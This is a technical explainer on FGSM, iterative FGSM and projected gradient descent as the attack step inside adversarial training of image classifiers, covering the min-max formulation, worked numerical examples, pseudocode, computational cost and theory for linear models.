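# FGSM, iterative FGSM and PGD as the inner step of adversarial training: how they work, what they achieve and where they fail

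## The training problem and the attacker it assumes

Adversarial training makes a machine-learning classifier harder to fool. An algorithm slightly alters each labelled training example to raise the classifier's error, and the classifier then learns to give the correct label anyway. The US standards institute NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, lists adversarial training as one of three classes of defence that have proved resilient, while later attacks defeated a much larger number of other defences.

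Adversarial training needs a fast way to find harmful alterations, because one training run needs millions of them. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), its iterated form, and projected gradient descent (PGD) are three closely related algorithms for finding them. All three use the gradients of the model being trained and keep every pixel within a fixed distance of its original value.

### One loss, two gradients

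An image classifier receives an image x as a list of numbers, one for each pixel and colour channel, usually scaled to run from 0 to 1. It computes a score for every possible label and outputs the label with the highest score. The scores depend on the model's parameters θ, the adjustable weights, of which a modern network has millions. Training also needs a loss L(θ, x, y), which measures how wrong the model is on one example with correct label y. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. The loss is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9, and about 4.6 when it is 0.01. Cross-entropy is a surrogate loss, a smooth replacement for the count of errors that people care about. Training doesn't use the count itself because it jumps between 0 and 1 on each example, which gives an optimiser no slope to follow.

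The loss depends on both θ and x, so it has a gradient with respect to each. The parameter gradient gives, for every weight, the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly while the image stayed the same. Ordinary training repeatedly moves the weights a small step against this gradient. The input gradient gives the same rate for every pixel, with the weights held fixed. Its sign shows whether brightening or darkening each pixel would change the loss in the wanted direction, which is how *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) explains the fast gradient sign method. Backpropagation, the standard procedure for computing gradients in a network, computes either one efficiently. Ordinary training doesn't use the input gradient, but an attack follows it to change the image in a way that raises the loss.

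### Adversarial examples and the box around an image

The term "adversarial example" comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They optimised the input of a trained network to raise its error, and for every network and every image they studied, they found a barely visible change that produced a wrong label. In one set of photographs, the network labelled every altered picture an ostrich. Lecture notes from MIT give a similar example, in which a classifier labels an altered picture of a pig as an airliner.

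The damage depends on a perturbation's direction as well as its size. Szegedy and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to images of handwritten digits. The digits were hardly readable, but the network still classified 51% of them correctly. Optimised perturbations about a sixteenth as large reduced its accuracy to zero. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) calculate the effect in a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m. If every input changes by ε in the direction that raises the output, the output rises by εmn. The effect therefore grows with the number of pixels, even though no pixel changes by more than ε. Random changes mostly cancel because each is as likely to lower the output as to raise it.

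Training against such changes requires a definition of "small". The usual L-infinity budget permits a perturbation δ if no coordinate of it exceeds ε in absolute value, or ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε. The permitted images fill a box centred on x with sides of length 2ε, so each pixel can change by up to ε independently of the others. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes that the result must also be a valid image, so implementations clip any value outside the pixel range.

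Goodfellow and colleagues justified this box by the limited precision of digital images. An 8-bit image discards all detail finer than 1/255 of the range, so a classifier has no good reason to react to a smaller change. The argument is sound, but it covers only budgets smaller than the ones in common use. For larger budgets the justification is perceptual. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) wanted a set of changes that captures similarity to the human eye. They took the box as a natural candidate and left better notions of similarity to future research. The box is a rough stand-in for visual similarity, because shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel can take it outside the box, though hardly anyone would notice the change.

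The size of the box depends on the dataset, and a few conventions dominate:

- MNIST is a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, with 784 pixels each. The usual budget is 0.3 on the scale from 0 to 1.
- CIFAR-10 consists of colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as cats and trucks. The usual budget is 8/255, or about 0.03. Mądry and colleagues write it simply as 8.
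- ImageNet holds much larger photographs in a thousand categories. The common budget is 4/255.

The MNIST figure looks very large beside the others, but it is defensible because the images are nearly black and white. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) reports that over 80% of the pixels in an average image are exactly 0 or 1, and only 6% are between 0.2 and 0.8. A digit with its pixels shifted by 0.3 is still easy to read. But Mądry and colleagues point out that an attacker who may move each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image into a uniform grey, which no classifier could identify.

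These conventions have barely changed. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) still uses 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10, along with the smaller budgets 0.1 and 2/255. Keeping the budgets fixed makes results from different years comparable, which is probably a better reason for the exact numbers than any argument about human vision.

### The min-max problem

Ordinary training looks for parameters that make the average loss small. Mądry and colleagues put an attacker inside that average:

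$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

Here D is the distribution of labelled images, and 𝔼 is the average over it. For one image x with label y, the inner maximisation searches the box for the perturbation δ with the highest loss. The outer minimisation adjusts θ to make this worst-case loss, averaged over images, small. Mądry and colleagues trace problems of this form to the statistician Abraham Wald, who worked on them in the 1930s and 1940s.

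The maximum is inside the minimum, so the attacker chooses δ after θ is fixed, with full knowledge of θ, and may choose a different δ for every image. The model therefore has to do well against the perturbations that are worst for its own parameters.

The formulation is attractive because a low value amounts to a guarantee. If the worst cross-entropy loss in the box around an image is below ln 2, about 0.69, the model gives the correct label a probability above one half everywhere in that box. No permitted perturbation, however it is computed, can then change the model's answer.

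Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a network of useful size. Training instead uses an inner maximiser, an algorithm that searches the box and returns some δ. The loss at that δ is a lower bound on the true maximum, so training minimises a lower bound on the loss it is meant to reduce. The bound can fall because the model has become robust or because the search has stopped working on that model. Any account of FGSM and PGD as training methods has to distinguish these two cases.

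### One turn of the training loop

*Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) uses typical settings for CIFAR-10: a ResNet-18 (a moderate-sized convolutional network), batches of 128 images, and 110 passes through the training data.

Each training step begins with a batch of 128 images and their labels. The program holds the parameters θ fixed and runs the inner maximiser, which uses one or more gradients of the loss with respect to each image x to produce a perturbed copy x + δ. The program then computes the loss on the perturbed copies with the original labels, takes the gradient with respect to θ, and moves θ a small step against it. It discards the perturbed images and runs the attack on the next batch against the updated model.

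Training must renew the perturbations as the parameters change, since a perturbation that fooled the old parameters may be harmless to the new ones. Goodfellow and colleagues describe continually updating the supply of adversarial examples so that the model learns to resist attacks on its current version. Szegedy and colleagues had earlier kept a pool of adversarial examples and replaced part of it during training, but each example required a slow constrained optimisation, which made large experiments impractical. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so 110 passes over them require about 43,000 parameter updates and 5.5 million perturbations. An attack with k gradient steps adds k forward and backward passes to the one that the update needs. FGSM, with a single step, therefore roughly doubles the computation needed for training, and a seven-step attack multiplies it by about eight.

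Goodfellow and colleagues gave equal weight to the loss on clean images and the loss on perturbed ones, whereas Mądry and colleagues trained only on perturbed images, as the min-max problem prescribes. The parameter update treats δ as a constant, although δ was computed from the model. For sign-based attacks, Goodfellow and colleagues explain that the derivative of the sign function is zero or undefined everywhere, so gradient descent cannot account for how the perturbation would change with θ.

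### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker can read the model's parameters and so compute gradients of its loss. Tramèr and colleagues formally define this attacker as also knowing the architecture, the training data, the training algorithm and the random numbers used in training. A transfer attack doesn't require access to the target's parameters. The attacker trains a separate model on similar data, computes perturbations on that model, and applies them to the target. This works because adversarial examples for one network tend to work on others too. Szegedy and colleagues found this even between networks trained on disjoint halves of the training set.

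Transferred attacks are usually much weaker than attacks computed on the target network itself. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network against seven-step PGD with a budget of 8/255, then attacked it with seven-step PGD perturbations computed on three networks. The network classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 50.0% when the perturbations were computed on the network itself, to 64.2% when they came from an independently trained copy, and to 86.0% when they came from a copy trained only on natural images.

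In principle, a white-box attacker can always do at least as well as a transfer attacker, because someone who has the model's parameters can also train a second model and use the perturbations found on it. If a transfer attack beats a white-box attack in an experiment, the white-box algorithm has not made full use of its access to the parameters. The likely cause is gradient masking, where the model's gradients mislead attacks even though harmful perturbations still exist.

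For an outsider, white-box access is a strong assumption, because a commercial model's parameters may be on a company's server. NIST regards attacks that need little or no such knowledge as more practical. It also cites a study of a commercial phishing-page detector in which the attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images and used no optimisation. During training, however, the defender has the parameters and the correct labels in memory, and computing an input gradient takes one more backward pass. The defender can therefore always train against a white-box attack, even when attackers of the deployed model will have to rely on transfer. Since the inner maximum ranges over every δ in the box, a model that truly resisted the worst δ would also resist the transferred ones.

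### Clean and robust accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of defended models, defines robust accuracy in the strict sense as the share that the model classifies correctly under every permitted perturbation. It cannot exceed clean accuracy, since leaving the image unaltered is one of the permitted options. It is also impractical to compute for most networks, because the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, which means that no known method stays fast as the problem grows.

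Researchers report robust accuracy as the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly under a particular attack. This is an upper bound on the strict robust accuracy, which counts only the images that no perturbation in the allowed box can make the model misclassify. A weak attack, or a strong one with a badly chosen step size, leaves the bound loose and makes the model look more robust than it is, so a robust accuracy means little without the name of the attack and the budget. RobustBench uses AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks run in sequence, each on the images that withstood the earlier ones. Mathematical verifiers give a lower bound because they count only the images for which they can prove that the whole box is safe. This bound is often much lower than the one from attacks when the model wasn't trained with the verifier in mind.

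Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, collected clean and robust accuracy for 186 models from the RobustBench ranking. The 98 CIFAR-10 models with a budget of 8/255 average 87.5% clean accuracy and 53.4% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. For the 30 ImageNet models at 4/255, the averages are 73.1% and 46.7%. The most robust CIFAR-10 model reaches 93.6% clean and 75.3% robust accuracy, while the best classifier without adversarial training reaches 99.5% clean accuracy.

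## How the three attacks compute a perturbation

FGSM computes one input gradient and takes one step. Iterative FGSM and PGD take several smaller steps and compute a new gradient before each.

### From the gradient to its sign

Let g be the input gradient at the clean image, with one component gᵢ for each pixel and colour channel. For a small perturbation δ, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

$$L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \approx L(\theta, x, y) + \sum_i g_i \delta_i$$

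The first term does not depend on δ. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore replaced the inner maximisation with a much easier problem: make the sum as large as possible while keeping every δᵢ between −ε and ε. The sum has one term per coordinate, and the limit on one coordinate is the same whatever the others do, so each term has its own separate maximum. If gᵢ is positive, the best choice is δᵢ = ε. If gᵢ is negative, it is δᵢ = −ε. In both cases the term contributes ε|gᵢ|. The solution is

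$$\delta = \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

and the linear approximation predicts that the loss will rise by ε‖g‖₁, which is ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's components. This formula is the fast gradient sign method. It places the image at a corner of the box, except that a pixel with a gradient of exactly zero stays where it is. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 coordinates, so its box has 2³⁰⁷² corners, and FGSM picks one of them with a single gradient.

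Taking the sign of the gradient discards the size of each component, so a pixel that hardly affects the loss moves as far as the most influential one. This doesn't reduce how far the other pixels can move, because the L∞ norm limits each pixel's change separately.

A limit on Euclidean length, ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε, would give a different attack, because changing an unimportant pixel would leave less room to change the important ones. The best perturbation is then εg/‖g‖₂, the gradient rescaled to length ε. An L1 limit, which caps the sum of the absolute changes, favours putting the whole change into the coordinate with the largest gradient. *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (2019) derives all of these cases from Hölder's inequality. Under an Lp limit, the best δᵢ is proportional to sign(gᵢ)|gᵢ|^(q−1), where 1/p + 1/q = 1. For the L-infinity norm, q is 1,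 so the exponent is zero and only the sign of gᵢ matters. For L2, the exponent is 1, which gives back the gradient. *Old Optimizer, New Norm* (2024) includes the same result in a study of optimisation algorithms, where it lists sign descent as steepest descent under the infinity norm.

The weak point of the derivation is the linear approximation. *Improved robustness to adversarial examples using Lipschitz regularization of the loss* (2018) shows that the loss at the FGSM point differs from the true maximum in the box by a term of order ε². For small budgets, halving ε therefore cuts the shortfall to about a quarter. At a budget such as 8/255, the shortfall depends on how sharply the loss curves near the image, which the formula does not give.

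### A worked example with two inputs

We can check the formula by hand on logistic regression. The model computes a score s = w·x + b and predicts the label +1 if the score is positive and −1 if it is negative. Its loss is ln(1 + e^(−ys)), the cross-entropy for two classes. In this example, w = (2, −1), b = 0, the input x = (0.5, 0.2) has label y = +1, and the budget is ε = 0.3.

The clean score is 2 × 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.8, so the model classifies the input correctly, with a loss of 0.37. The gradient of the loss with respect to x is −yσ(−ys)w, where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function. Since σ(−0.8) is 0.31, the gradient is (−0.62, 0.31). Its sign is (−1, +1), so FGSM lowers the first input by 0.3 and raises the second by 0.3. The perturbed input (0.2, 0.5) has a score of 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, so the model now predicts the wrong label, and the loss has risen to 0.74.

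The score fell by 0.9, which is ε‖w‖₁ = 0.3 × 3. No other point in the box gives a higher loss. The scores at the other three corners are 0.5, 1.1 and 1.7. FGSM finds the exact worst case here even though the loss is curved, because the loss depends on x only through the score and always rises as ys falls. However, because of the curvature, the linear approximation underestimates the new loss as 0.65.

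With an L2 limit of the same ε, the best perturbation would be (−0.27, 0.13). It lowers the score only to 0.13, so the model still gives the right answer. The comparison slightly favors the box, whose corner is 0.42 from x in Euclidean distance. An L2 step of that length would lower the score to −0.15, slightly below the score FGSM reaches, but it would move the first input by 0.38 and so leave the box. The gap between the two limits becomes very large in high dimensions. A corner of the CIFAR-10 box at 8/255 is about 1.74 from the clean image in Euclidean distance, although no coordinate has changed by more than 0.031.

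Goodfellow and colleagues ran the same attack on a logistic regression model that separates handwritten 3s from 7s. With ε = 0.25, the attack raised the model's error rate from 1.6% to 99%. It needs only two patterns for the whole dataset, because the gradient has the same sign as the weights for one digit and the opposite sign for the other. A person would see no connection between these patterns and either digit.

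### Iterative FGSM

A neural network's gradient changes from point to point. FGSM reads it once, at the clean image, and then moves the full distance ε in that direction. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, proposed the obvious remedy of applying FGSM several times with a small step size α:

$$x_0 = x, \qquad x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\big(x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x_t, y))\big)$$

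They called this the basic iterative method, and many later papers shorten the name to BIM. The clipping rule applies to each pixel separately. On the scale from 0 to 255, with xᵢ the clean value and zᵢ the value after the step, the result is

$$\min\{255,\; x_i+\epsilon,\; \max\{0,\; x_i-\epsilon,\; z_i\}\}$$

With ε = 8, a pixel with a clean value of 100 must stay between 92 and 108, and one with a clean value of 250 must stay between 242 and 255. The limits are always set from the clean image, so the steps cannot add up to a change larger than ε.

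Kurakin and colleagues set α to 1, which changes each pixel by one grey level per step, and ran min(ε + 4, 1.25ε) steps, or 10 steps for ε = 8. They chose this number heuristically to let the image reach the edge of the box while keeping the computation manageable.

Iteration changes the outcome only if some component of the gradient changes sign between steps. In the logistic regression example none does, so three steps of 0.1 end at the same corner as one step of 0.3. In a deep network many components can change sign. A pixel that moved up in the first few steps may then move down, so the final perturbation can lie anywhere in the box, not just at a corner.

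*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) reports attacks on an ImageNet classifier that had received only ordinary training and had a clean accuracy of about 78%. In one pair of attacks, each image was moved towards the label to which the classifier gave the lowest probability, using the same sign steps to lower the loss for that label instead of raising the loss for the correct one. A single step left accuracy at 30.8% with a budget of 2/255 and at 29.5% with 16/255, so making the budget eight times as large barely strengthened the attack. Many small steps left accuracy at 23.3% with the smaller budget and 0.7% with the larger one.

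Iterating helped much less when the attack raised the loss for the correct label. Accuracy was 31% to 37% under FGSM across budgets from 2/255 to 32/255, and still 25.9% under iterative FGSM at 16/255. The choice of objective evidently mattered about as much as the number of steps.

### Projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent is a standard method for optimising a function inside a permitted region. It takes a step along the gradient and, if the step ends outside the region, projects the result onto the nearest permitted point. Mądry and colleagues used it for the inner maximisation in adversarial training, starting from a random point and stepping along the sign of the gradient.

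The name "projected gradient descent" is slightly misleading. The attack increases the loss L, so it is descent only on −L, and each step goes in the steepest direction under the chosen norm rather than along the gradient itself. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, use the more accurate term "projected steepest descent". They take steepest steps because the raw gradient at a data point is usually too small for efficient progress. In logistic regression, for example, the gradient contains the factor σ(−ys), which is 0.31 at a score of 0.8 but only 0.000045 at a score of 10. A multiplier that suits the first input would barely move the second. A sign step moves every coordinate by exactly α in both cases, and Mądry and colleagues chose sign steps because they make the step size easier to set.

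Maini and colleagues define the projection of δ as the permitted perturbation with the smallest squared distance from δ. For the L-infinity box, projection is clipping, which replaces any coordinate outside the interval from −ε to ε with the nearer end. This gives the nearest point because the squared distance is a sum over coordinates and each coordinate has its own interval. Under an L2 limit, projection would instead shrink the whole vector until its length was ε.

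The three algorithms fit into a short listing, with pixels on the scale from 0 to 1:

```
FGSM(x, y, ε)
    g ← gradient of L(θ, x, y) with respect to x
    return clip(x + ε·sign(g), 0, 1)

ITERATIVE FGSM(x, y, ε, α, k)
    x' ← x
    return STEPS(x', x, y, ε, α, k)

PGD-k(x, y, ε, α, k)
    x' ← clip(x + uniform noise in [−ε, ε], 0, 1)
    return STEPS(x', x, y, ε, α, k)

STEPS(x', x, y, ε, α, k)
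    repeat k times
        g  ← gradient of L(θ, x', y) with respect to x'
        x' ← x' + α·sign(g)
        x' ← clip(x', x − ε, x + ε)
        x' ← clip(x', 0, 1)
    return x'
```

The first line of the loop has to compute the gradient at the current point x'. The formula printed by Mądry and colleagues uses the clean image x instead, which must be a slip. If the gradient were always computed at x, every step would point the same way and, given enough steps, the attack would end at the same corner as FGSM.

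### What the names mean in practice

In the listing, iterative FGSM and PGD differ only in their starting point. Iterative FGSM starts at the clean image, while PGD usually starts at a random point in the box. Without the random start, the two programs return identical images for the same α and k.

Papers disagree on whether a random start is what distinguishes PGD from the basic iterative method. Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, define PGD as the basic iterative method with uniform random noise as its starting point. Maini and colleagues say that the basic iterative method, including its start from the unperturbed input, is what the literature usually calls an L-infinity PGD attack. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, start PGD with "δ = 0 or randomly initialized" in their pseudocode, but count repeated random starts as part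 of the method in their text. *TabAttackBench* (2025), a benchmark of attacks on tabular data, wrongly credits PGD with adding both the random start and the projection, although the clipping in the basic iterative method is already the projection.

Software uses the name "PGD" just as loosely. An older version of Foolbox, an open-source library of attacks, listed a PGD attack "without random start". In a later version, the random start is optional but on by default, and the default is 40 steps of ε/30 each. For the MNIST budget of 0.3, that gives a step of 0.01, which Mądry and colleagues used on that dataset. On CIFAR-10 they used 7 steps of 2/255, each a quarter of the budget. The name "PGD" alone doesn't specify an attack, so a reader who wants to reproduce a result also needs the budget, the step size, the number of steps, the kind of start and the number of restarts.

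### Steps and starts on a curve

A loss with a single input shows what these settings do. Suppose that the loss at perturbation δ is

$$L(\delta) = 1 + \sin(3\delta), \qquad -1 \le \delta \le 1$$

The clean input is at δ = 0, where the loss is 1. To the right, the curve rises to its maximum of 2 at δ ≈ 0.52 and then falls. To the left, it drops to 0 in a valley at δ ≈ −0.52 and then rises towards the left wall of the box.

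FGSM computes the slope at zero, which is 3, and takes a full step of size 1 to the right. It lands at δ = 1, where the loss is 1.14, although the linear approximation predicted 4. The direction was correct, but the step went over the peak and most of the way down the other side. With a budget of 0.3, FGSM would have stopped at δ = 0.3 with a loss of 1.78, the highest value in that smaller box.

Iterative FGSM with steps of 0.25 does much better on the full box:

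| Steps taken | δ | Loss | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 1.68 | 2.20 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1.78 | −1.88 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 0.21 |

After two steps the attack is almost at the maximum. The slope there is small but still positive, so the third step overshoots and the fourth goes back. The attack then keeps alternating between 0.50 and 0.75, because sign steps with a fixed α don't shrink near a peak. An attack that returns its last point would do slightly worse with five steps than with four.

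The result of PGD also depends on where it starts. Suppose it starts at δ = −0.8, on the far side of the valley. The slope there is negative, so the first step goes left to −1.05, and the projection moves the point back to −1, the edge of the allowed range. The slope at −1 is also negative, so every later step goes left and is projected back to the same point. The attack ends with a loss of 0.86, which is lower than the loss of the clean input. Taking more steps or smaller ones would not help.

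Every start to the left of the valley's lowest point, about 24% of the box, ends this way. Given enough steps, all the others finish within one step of the peak. Starting at the clean input happens to be safer than starting at random on this curve, but the clean input may be in the wrong place on another, and iterative FGSM would then fail every time. A random start also helps against gradient masking. Shafahi and colleagues trace the use of initial noise to Tramèr and colleagues, who added it to FGSM to attack models that mask their gradients.

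### Choosing the step size, the number of steps and the restarts

Smaller steps let the attack finish closer to a peak in the loss, but it needs more of them to get there. On the sine curve, steps of 0.05 would bring the final point within 0.05 of the peak, for a loss of at least 1.98, but the attack would need ten steps from the clean input instead of two.

The product kα is the farthest that any coordinate can travel. It must be at least ε for an attack from the clean image to reach the edge of the box, and at least 2ε for an attack that may start at one edge and need to reach the opposite one. Neither setting used by Mądry and colleagues reaches 2ε. Forty steps of 0.01 cover 0.4 of the 0.6 between the edges on MNIST, and seven steps of 2/255 cover 14/255 of the 16/255 on CIFAR-10. If the gradient always pushed a coordinate the same way, the coordinate could reach the edge from about 67%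 of random starts on MNIST and 88% on CIFAR-10. The shortfall is modest, and many coordinates don't need to reach an edge at all.

FGSM with a random start is PGD with a single step. Wong and colleagues train with this version. The step size α determines how many coordinates of the perturbation end up at the limit of the budget. If the budget is 8/255 and each coordinate starts at a uniformly random point in its interval, a step of 8/255 followed by clipping leaves a coordinate at an endpoint in half of all cases. With a step of 10/255, the share is 62.5%. A step of 16/255 puts every coordinate at an endpoint, so the perturbation is again a corner of the box, as in ordinary FGSM. Training results differ sharply between these step sizes.

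Restarts deal with bad starting points. The attacker runs PGD several times from independent random points and keeps the perturbation with the highest loss. On the sine curve, one run fails with probability 0.24, two runs both fail with probability 0.06, and five all fail with probability below 0.001. When Mądry and colleagues attacked their adversarially trained MNIST model with 40-step PGD, its accuracy fell from 93.2% with a single start to 90.4% with 20. Increasing the steps to 100 with a single start lowered it less, to 91.8%.

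An evaluation should use restarts because one successful perturbation is enough to show that an image is not robust. For training, Mądry and colleagues see no benefit in restarting within a batch, since each image gets a new random start in the next pass through the data. If an image's loss looked like the sine curve throughout a run of 110 passes, about 26 of its 110 starts would end at the wrong wall and the other 84 near the peak, so the model would train on the harmful perturbation often enough to learn from it.

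Using one random start on each successive pass only approximates the effect of restarts. Restarts keep only the worst of several perturbations for the current parameters, while successive passes train on all of them, including weak ones, and the parameters change in between. But m restarts multiply the attack's computation by m, and the same computation could be used for more steps per attack or more parameter updates. The argument for a single start is best understood as a judgement about where computation helps most. It also depends on the start being random, because iterative FGSM starts from the same point on every pass and can reach a different perturbation only if the parameters have changed.

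### Counting passes

A forward pass computes the loss from the image, and a backward pass computes the gradients of that loss. Each attack step needs its own forward and backward pass, because it uses the input gradient at the current point. The parameter update needs another pair, because the attack ran its last pair before the final step changed the image.

For an attack with k steps, that makes k + 1 forward-backward pairs per update:

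| Inner maximiser | Attack steps | Forward-backward pairs per update |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 0 | 1 |
| FGSM, with or without a random start | 1 | 2 |
| PGD-7, as on CIFAR-10 | 7 | 8 |
| Iterative FGSM with ε = 8/255 and α = 1/255 | 10 | 11 |
| PGD-40, as on MNIST | 40 | 41 |

Shafahi and colleagues also count k + 1 pairs of forward and backward passes. Wong and colleagues state that PGD training with N steps is typically N times slower than ordinary training, which leaves out the pair for the weight update. The omission hardly matters for 40 steps, but for one step it would mean that FGSM training takes no longer than ordinary training. Wong and colleagues do include this pair when they discuss FGSM.

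The count is a good but inexact guide to the compute each update takes. An attack step needs no gradients for the weights, so a program that skips them saves part of the backward pass, but generating noise and clipping add a little time. The count doesn't include how many updates a method needs before the model is good.

The "free" adversarial training of Shafahi and colleagues reduces computation by getting both the input gradient and the parameter gradient from one backward pass at the current perturbed images. The program uses the parameter gradient to update the parameters and the input gradient to move the perturbation by a sign step of size ε, then clips the perturbation to the box. It repeats this m times on each batch but makes m times fewer passes through the dataset, so the total number of forward-backward pairs is the same as in ordinary training. *Defense That Attacks* (2025)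 describes multi-step PGD as the typical way to approximate the inner maximisation, but trains its own models with the free method to reduce the overhead.

This saving makes the perturbation fit the model less well. Each sign step uses a gradient computed before the latest parameter update, so the perturbation is always one update out of date. Each new batch also starts from the previous batch's perturbations, which were computed for different images. Wong and colleagues saw little reason why these should be good starting points. They suspected that the method worked mainly because the starting perturbation wasn't zero, so they tried FGSM with a random start.

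## Theory of the inner maximum and of training on its approximation

### Linear models, where FGSM is exact

Because FGSM finds the worst point in the box on logistic regression, the maximum in the training problem has a simple formula. Write the clean loss as ζ(−y(w·x + b)), where ζ(z) = ln(1 + eᶻ) is the softplus function. The FGSM perturbation, δ = −εy·sign(w), adds ε‖w‖₁ to the argument, so the training problem becomes

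$$\min_{w,b}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\zeta\big(\epsilon\|w\|_1 - y(w\cdot x+b)\big)\right]$$

Goodfellow and colleagues print the loss as ζ(y(ε‖w‖₁ − w·x − b)), where the label multiplies the penalty as well as the score. They take the sign of the gradient to be −sign(w), which is true only for label +1. For label −1, their formula subtracts the penalty, so the attack appears to lower the loss. With the earlier weights w = (2, −1), b = 0 and ε = 0.3, an input with label −1 and a score of −0.8 has a clean loss of 0.37 and a worst-case loss of 0.74, but the printed formula gives 0.17. Ribeiro, Schön and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training*, correctly multiply only the score by the label. They also cover other budgets. For example, a limit on the Euclidean length of δ replaces ‖w‖₁ with ‖w‖₂.

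The formula resembles L1 weight decay, an older technique that adds λ‖w‖₁ to the loss to keep weights small, but adversarial training puts the norm inside the softplus. Under weight decay, the pressure to shrink the norm is always λ. In adversarial training it is ε·σ(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b)), where σ is the logistic function, so it depends on the example's score after the attack. An example that the attack moves exactly to the decision boundary contributes a pressure of ε/2, while one that still has a score of 5 on the correct side after the attack contributes only 0.007ε. Goodfellow and colleagues conclude that the penalty can fade once a model is confident enough, and that weight decay is more pessimistic. They add that if the model underfits, the penalty stays and makes the underfitting worse.

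Goodfellow and colleagues experimented with a deep network on MNIST, so the linear formula is only a guide to their results. Adversarial training with ε = 0.25 worked well. With L1 weight decay on the first layer, even a coefficient of 0.0025 left the network stuck at over 5% error on its training data. Smaller coefficients let it train but brought no benefit. The researchers explain that weight decay overestimates what the attacker can do. It penalises the weights of every output as if the attacker could choose a separate perturbation for each output, although usually no single perturbation lines up with all of them.

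The same derivation works for regression. With squared error, the worst-case loss on one example is (|y − x·β| + ε‖β‖₁)², where β holds the coefficients. This is close to the Lasso, the standard method for fitting linear models with few nonzero coefficients, which adds an L1 penalty to the squared error. According to *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (2023), one advantage of the adversarial version is that a suitable ε doesn't depend on how noisy the data are. Ribeiro and colleagues tried a default ε on the genomes of 504 lines of wheat. Their model explained 35% of the variance in a trait, against 38% for a Lasso tuned by cross-validation, a difference well within the uncertainty of either figure. When they perturbed test inputs by up to 0.2, the adversarially trained model predicted better than the Lasso on all seven of the other datasets they tried.

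Even with an exact attack, the outer minimisation can be slow. The norm ‖w‖₁ has a kink wherever a weight crosses zero, and on such functions the error bound for gradient descent shrinks only as 1/√k after k steps. Ribeiro and colleagues remove the kinks by replacing the norm with an extra variable t and requiring t ≥ ‖w‖₁. The bound then shrinks as 1/k, or as 1/k² with momentum.

The optimiser also affects which robust classifier the training finds. For a linear classifier, the smallest L-infinity perturbation that reaches the decision boundary has size |w·x + b|/‖w‖₁. In the example above, this is 0.8/3, or about 0.27, so a budget of 0.3 was enough to change the label. *The best algorithm for adversarial training* argues that training should enlarge this margin, but that gradient descent has an implicit bias towards a different one. For linear models, it proposes steepest-descent steps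 in the norm dual to the attacker's.

A third complication is how the classifier and the attacker take turns. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, study a game in which each side in turn makes the best reply to the other's last move. They prove that play may never settle, even for a linear classifier, although the game has a single equilibrium and the classifier there is robust. For example, let the loss be θδ, where the classifier chooses θ and the attacker chooses δ, both between −1 and 1. If the attacker plays δ = 1, the classifier's best reply is θ = −1. The attacker then switches to δ = −1, the best reply becomes θ = 1, and the cycle repeats, while the equilibrium is at θ = 0. The usual training loop swings less because it moves θ by a small step instead of all the way to the best reply. If the steps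 shrink over time, θ approaches zero.

### What is lost in a network

Logistic regression has only one score, but with three classes FGSM can already miss the worst case, even when every score is linear. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Latorre and colleagues, 2023) describes a classifier with two inputs and the scores (−x₂, −x₁, x₁). At the input (0, −1) the scores are (1, 0, 0), and class 1 is correct.

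Suppose the attacker has an L-infinity budget of 0.8. Raising x₂ lowers the score of class 1, so FGSM moves x₂ to −0.2. But the derivative with respect to x₁ is zero, because moving x₁ raises the score of one wrong class as much as it lowers the score of the other. FGSM therefore leaves x₁ unchanged and stops at a loss of 0.97, with the classifier still correct. At the corner (0.8, −0.2), the loss is 1.16 and the classifier chooses class 3. Iterative FGSM also misses this corner, since the derivative stays zero along the line x₁ = 0. PGD with a random start almost never begins on that line, so it moves away from the line and, given enough steps, reaches one of the two harmful corners.

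Most deep networks use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through. Each pattern of active and inactive units gives a different linear map from pixels to scores, and the gradient at the clean image describes only one of them. The loss can have many separate peaks in the box, and gradient steps climb toward the nearest one.

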